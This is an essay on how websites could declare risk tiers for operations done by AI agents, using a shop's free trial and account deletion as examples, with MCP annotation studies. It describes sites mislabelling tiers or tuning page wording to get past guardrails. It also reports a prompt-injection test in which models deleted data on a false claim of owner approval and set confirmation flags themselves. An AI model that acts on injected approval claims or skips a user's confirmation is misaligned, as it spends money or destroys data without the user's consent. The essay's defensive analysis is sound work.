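Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" when a person has the right to demand it, but sets no fixed period. There are exceptions, such as records the law obliges the organisation to keep. Under Article 12, the organisation must tell the person what it has done within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. Neither article mentions grace periods. A shop that imposes a long wait on someone who has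 clearly asked for erasure could be in breach, so it should explain the wait and offer immediate erasure to anyone who wants it.

### Grading an operation that has a way back

The grace period reduces the actual risk, and the earlier formula for expected loss shows by how much. Take the account worth $2,000 to its owner, and suppose that 95% of users who didn't want the deletion notice in time and spend a dollar's worth of effort cancelling it. The expected loss from an unwanted deletion falls from $2,000 to

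$$L = 0.05 \times 2000 + 0.95 \times 1 = 100.95.$$

If 2% of proposed deletions are unwanted, the value of asking falls from $40 to about $2. A question costs 25 cents, so the agent should keep asking, but the case for the strictest treatment is weaker. The 95% is invented, and the shop should replace it with its own figure by counting how many people cancel in time and how many write to support afterwards.

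The shop can then divide deletion into two operations with different tiers:

```toml
[[operation]]
name = "schedule_deletion"
tier = "high"
ask_first = "confirm"
undo_with = "cancel_deletion"
undo_free_minutes = 43200

[[operation]]
name = "erase_now"
tier = "critical"
ask_first = "confirm and log in again"
```

The shop now requires a fresh login for the step that nobody can reverse. A cautious shop may still require one for scheduling the deletion too, since a customer deletes an account only once and an extra minute is little trouble.

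Scheduling a deletion should stay above medium, even though the user can undo it without help and for free, because a user who misses the email loses the account. The draft order can be medium because it expires and leaves nothing behind if the user does nothing, provided that the hold is short and there are enough lamps for other customers.

The same reasoning applies to orders placed overnight, when the hour for free cancellation may pass before the user wakes up. The shop could wait until ten in the morning to pack those orders or collect the money. The order would stay in the high tier because it goes ahead unless the user objects, but a user who sees the wrong lamp in their confirmation email at breakfast could still cancel for free, and the shop would lose only a few hours.

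## Wrong, outdated and dishonest tiers

The main objection to declared tiers is that the site writes them, and it may be careless or profit from a wrong one. Suppose the household shop introduces a membership that includes free delivery and costs nothing for the first week, then $15 a month. An agent buying a lamp finds an operation called `start_trial` that would save the user $6 on delivery. If the shop has rated the operation low in its manifest, the agent starts the trial without asking, and the user may not find out about the membership until the charge appears on a bank statement.

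### Four ways a tier goes wrong

Some wrong tiers are plain mistakes. A developer adding an operation that exports the order history might copy the entry for the product search, change the name and forget to update the tier. Such mistakes tend to come in groups. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of MCP tools with the code behind them. On servers with several mismatched tools, 66% of the mismatches were of that server's most common type, perhaps because developers reuse templates. One wrong tier is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the manifest.

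A correct tier can also become outdated. If the shop cuts free cancellation from an hour to ten minutes but nobody edits `undo_free_minutes`, agents will keep promising users an hour. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites a count by Bharti in which only 8.6% of 19,099 MCP servers rewrote their descriptions over 89 days. Many of the others may have had nothing to update, so the count doesn't measure how many descriptions are out of date.

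The shop can profit by understating the risk of its free trial. The trial belongs in the high tier because it leads to a payment, and cancelling is free only for someone who notices within a week. But the shop could argue that the trial fits AICP's medium tier for reversible operations, since it charges nothing today and anyone can cancel. Under MCP's hints, the shop could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false, because starting a subscription adds something and destroys nothing. If agents start 100 trials without being asked and 40 users take three months to notice, the shop earns $1,800.

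A site can also benefit from overstating risk. The same shop could rate cancelling the membership as critical, so that agents have to hand the job to the user, who may put it off. It could also rate its product search as critical to discourage agents that compare prices. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), who propose the `agent-permissions.json` file in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, expect that some sites won't welcome agents, especially those that depend on advertising and need people to look at their pages. A nervous developer may also overstate risk without meaning to deceive, rating everything high to avoid blame, and the extra questions add to approval fatigue.

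### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires client software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A comment in Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the project's programming library, is stricter and states that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server.

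According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review of the annotations how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The charter of the protocol's annotations group still lists the relationship between annotations and trust as an open question.

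Most clients treat a user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it. That is lenient even for software on the user's own computer, and it doesn't apply to websites, because users don't install them. An agent comparing lamps may visit twenty shops that its user has never heard of.

However, a false claim that an operation is safe can remove a check, while a false claim that it is dangerous usually only adds a confirmation question. The Model Context Protocol project points out that a read-only hint from an untrusted server can't justify skipping a confirmation, because skipping it makes sense only if the hint is true. A warning from the same server is still worth acting on. Read literally, the library's comment would forbid that too, but the blog allows software to use hints as one input among several if it checks them against other evidence.

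### How many annotations exist, and how many are wrong

Two studies from 2026 counted annotations on published MCP tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov queried every remote server in the official registry and got tools from 4,838. Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own machine, and 195 of them started and responded.

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
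|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers, July | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, local servers, August | 2,766 | 58.8% |

One publisher supplied 45% of the tools in the larger sample and set all four hints on every one of them, mostly from a template. Excluding that publisher, about half of the tools in each study have no annotations. Afsar also found that every server annotated either all its tools or none, so developers seem to decide once per project whether to annotate. In an earlier, hand-picked sample of popular and reference servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, but the share across the whole registry is probably higher.

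Neither study tested whether the annotations were true, and there seems to be no published audit that did so directly. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It examined the source code of 1,000 repositories from the same registry. AI models, checked against human labels on a sample, identified 269 destructive tools. By the study's definition, these can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The researchers then paired the tools with 41 programs that use MCP and calculated what would happen if every program asked the user about every tool except those annotated as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairs, the destructive tool would still run without approval because it is annotated as safe. Including destructive tools that the study's search had missed raises this to at least 10.6%.

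These percentages approximate how often tool declarations understate risk, but some of the cases may not be errors. A payment tool can be correctly declared non-destructive under MCP's definition and still count as destructive in this study. Part of the 5.4% therefore reflects MCP's narrow vocabulary, although the distinction may not matter to a user who has lost money. Human checkers also found that the AI models had labelled some reversible actions as destructive.

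The evidence about descriptions is better. Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had a description they could compare with code. Their AI-based checker, which was right about 97% of the time on a labelled sample of real tools, found 1,907 mismatches, or 11.2% of the tools it compared. In just over a third of the mismatches, the description overstated what the tool did, which is annoying but often harmless. In about a quarter, the description left out side effects. One of the worst examples was a trading tool that was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but whose code submitted the order directly.

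None of these studies looked at risk tiers on ordinary websites, and a shop's incentives differ from those of someone who publishes a free tool for programmers. Lying in an annotation also gains a site little at present, because most software ignores annotations. Yao and colleagues found that, by default, a destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41 programs. Of the exceptions, OpenAI's Codex CLI uses annotations to decide whether to ask the user, while Qwen Code leaves the decision to an AI classifier. Microsoft's VS Code normally asks about every call, but not for tools marked read-only. As more software relies on these labels, a false "safe" label will become more valuable to a dishonest site.

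### The strictest of three tiers

An agent runtime can use a site's declaration without trusting it. It takes the declared tier, the tier that a guardrail model infers and the minimum that the user has set, and applies the strictest:

$$t = \max(t_{\text{site}},\ t_{\text{model}},\ t_{\text{user}}).$$

The declaration can then make the agent more careful but never less so. At the household shop, the rule might work like this:

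| Operation | Site declares | Model infers | User's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search products | none | none | – | none |
| Start the free trial | low | high | – | high |
| Press a "Continue" button that places an order | high | low | – | high |
| Post a review | medium | medium | high for anything public | high |

If a site has no manifest, the runtime has to use only the other two values.

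To see what the combination achieves, suppose that sites under-label 5% of their high-risk operations, which is close to the figure from Yao and colleagues, and that the guardrail misses 24%, as the fine-tuned WebGuard model did. If the errors are independent and the user has set no minimum, the share that both miss is

$$0.05 \times 0.24 = 0.012,$$

or 1.2%. Out of 1,000 high-risk operations, the declarations alone would miss 50 and the guardrail alone 240, but together they would miss only 12. Over ten such operations, the chance of at least one miss is about 11%, compared with 40% for declarations alone and 94% for the guardrail alone.

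But the errors probably aren't independent. The relevant figure is the guardrail's miss rate on operations that the site has under-labelled, which can be much higher than 24%. Even on an honest site, a harmless-sounding name may mislead both the developer who grades the operation and the model that reads it.

A dishonest site makes the problem much worse because it writes the page as well as the manifest. The shop can label its trial button "Claim free delivery", put the monthly price behind a link and test different wordings on popular guardrails until one gets past them. If the guardrail misses 90% of under-labelled operations, the combined miss rate rises from 1.2% to 4.5%. It can't exceed 5%, since the rule never applies a lower tier than the site declares. But that limit is an average over all sites. At the dishonest shop, the tier for the trial is always too low, so the chance of a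 miss is 90%.

The runtime can reduce this dependence by keeping the declared tier out of the guardrail's input, so the model can't just copy it. The user's own minimum is also more robust if it depends on something the site can't disguise. For example, the runtime can always ask the user before entering card details, whatever the page calls the button. That doesn't help if the shop already has the card on file, and then the bank may be the only remaining check.

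### The cost in needless questions

Taking the strictest tier also combines the false alarms. If the site overstates 3% of harmless operations and the guardrail overstates 10%, again independently, the share that leads to a needless question is

$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.90 = 12.7\%.$$

Over 200 harmless actions, the user would get about 25 needless questions, compared with 6 if the runtime relied on the site and 20 if it relied on the guardrail. At 25 cents each, the 25 questions would cost a little over $6 of the user's time. They would also make the user less attentive to the question about the trial.

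Yao and colleagues estimated a similar burden on users for real tools. They looked at tools that a simple search rule had flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive. If programs asked the user about everything not annotated as safe, the share of these cases that led to a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% in ordinary applications. Most of these tools weren't annotated as safe, so users would get fewer unnecessary questions if more developers filled in the annotations correctly.

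The strictest-tier rule also loses much of the benefit of honest declarations. If a cautious guardrail treats every ambiguous checkout button as a payment, the agent will needlessly ask the user to confirm, even when a shop has declared that its button only opens a summary.

One solution is to let trusted sites lower the guardrail's tier, but never the user's own minimum. The Model Context Protocol project describes a similar approach for companies, in which annotations from a company's own servers can determine policy, while those from unknown servers are only informational. For shops, trust would need another basis, such as a record of tests.

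### Keeping declarations current and honest

An expiry date helps with outdated tiers. The A2WF Community Group's file has optional fields for the date of the last change, an expiry date and a link to the policy's history. Once the expiry date has passed, a runtime could treat every tier in the file as missing. But a script can renew the date every month without anyone checking the tiers. The shop's own software could prevent outdated tiers more reliably by blocking a release whenever someone changes an operation's code without reviewing its tier. Shi and colleagues similarly advise developers to maintain descriptions and code together.

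Agents can also hold an old copy of a file that the site has since corrected. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can state how long a copy stays valid (five minutes in the protocol's example), and it should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. Copies of the household shop's manifest stay valid for an hour. If the shop raises a tier, its server could refuse calls from agents that still use the previous version.

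Free-text fields need a different precaution. A dishonest shop could add a note to its trial saying that the user has already approved it. The A2WF Community Group's draft requires agents to treat such notes as data and never as instructions. This is easy for ordinary code but hard for a language model, which reads both as text. Yao and colleagues had a harmless tool return results that included a request to delete a second note. Some versions also claimed that the owner had approved the deletion. Four of the five models they tested carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 runs. Some of the test servers required the caller to set a confirmation flag, and the models often set it themselves. A gate should therefore read only fixed fields, such as the tier, and accept evidence of approval only from the user.

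Outside testers could check whether a site's tiers are accurate. They would open an account, start the trial, wait eight days and see whether a charge appears. Shi and colleagues were able to check tools against their code, but a shop's server code is private, so testers can only observe what it does. They also need to look like ordinary customers, or the shop could treat them differently. Automated tests would still need human review. Afsar cites research by Chen and colleagues on security scanners for MCP, in which people confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts.

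Signatures solve a narrower problem. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists among the protocol's weaknesses that manifests aren't signed and that clients don't store a hash of what the user approved. With such a hash, the runtime could detect a change to the `start_trial` entry and ask the user again. A signature would let a user prove later what the shop had declared on the day of the purchase. Neither the hash nor the signature would show that the declaration was true, and the shop can change what its server does without editing the manifest.

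That proof would matter more if false declarations had legal consequences. The A2WF Community Group expects its files to serve as evidence against agents that ignore a site's rules, but they could also be used against a site that misdescribes its own operations. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act already requires online sellers to clearly disclose the terms of a subscription like this one and get the customer's informed consent before charging them. It is less clear how the law applies when only an agent sees the terms.

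A tier is also a poor basis for a legal claim, because a shop can argue about what "medium" means. It has much less room to argue about `undo_free_minutes = 60` or a field that gives the monthly price after a trial, so manifests should state the facts behind a tier wherever possible. Strict liability for the tier might backfire, since a small shop could protect itself by rating everything critical or by not publishing a manifest.

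### The precedent of robots.txt

Since 1994, sites have used `robots.txt` to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, though nothing technical forces crawlers to obey. According to Marro and colleagues, the major search engines have consistently followed these rules, while scrapers that try to collect as much data as possible often ignore them. They conclude that such a file helps those who already have a reason to cooperate but can't give anyone that reason. They suspect that many web agents would follow a site's rules if they had the chance, which would let sites concentrate on blocking the rest.

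Agent providers have more reason to respect risk tiers than crawler operators have to obey `robots.txt`. Pausing before a high-risk order protects the agent's own user, and customers will blame the provider for unwanted purchases. A crawler that obeys `robots.txt` gives up pages for the site's benefit.

But that reason may not be strong enough. MCP's specification already recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, which also protects the user. Yet Yao and colleagues found no approval step by default in 32 of the 41 programs. Half of those were toolkits that leave the decision to application developers, but the other half were finished applications. Providers also compete on convenience, and users notice interruptions more than the accidents they prevent.

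Whether users want their agents to respect a tier also depends on whether the tier is right. If a shop tries to block price comparisons by rating its product search as critical, the user gains when the agent ignores the rating. In such cases, the past behavior of scrapers is a better guide to what agents will do than that of search engines.

The history of `robots.txt` also doesn't show whether sites will grade themselves honestly. The file states what a site's owner wants, which the owner has little reason to misstate. But a risk tier is a claim about what will happen to the user, and the household shop makes $15 a month from each person whose agent relies on the wrong tier.
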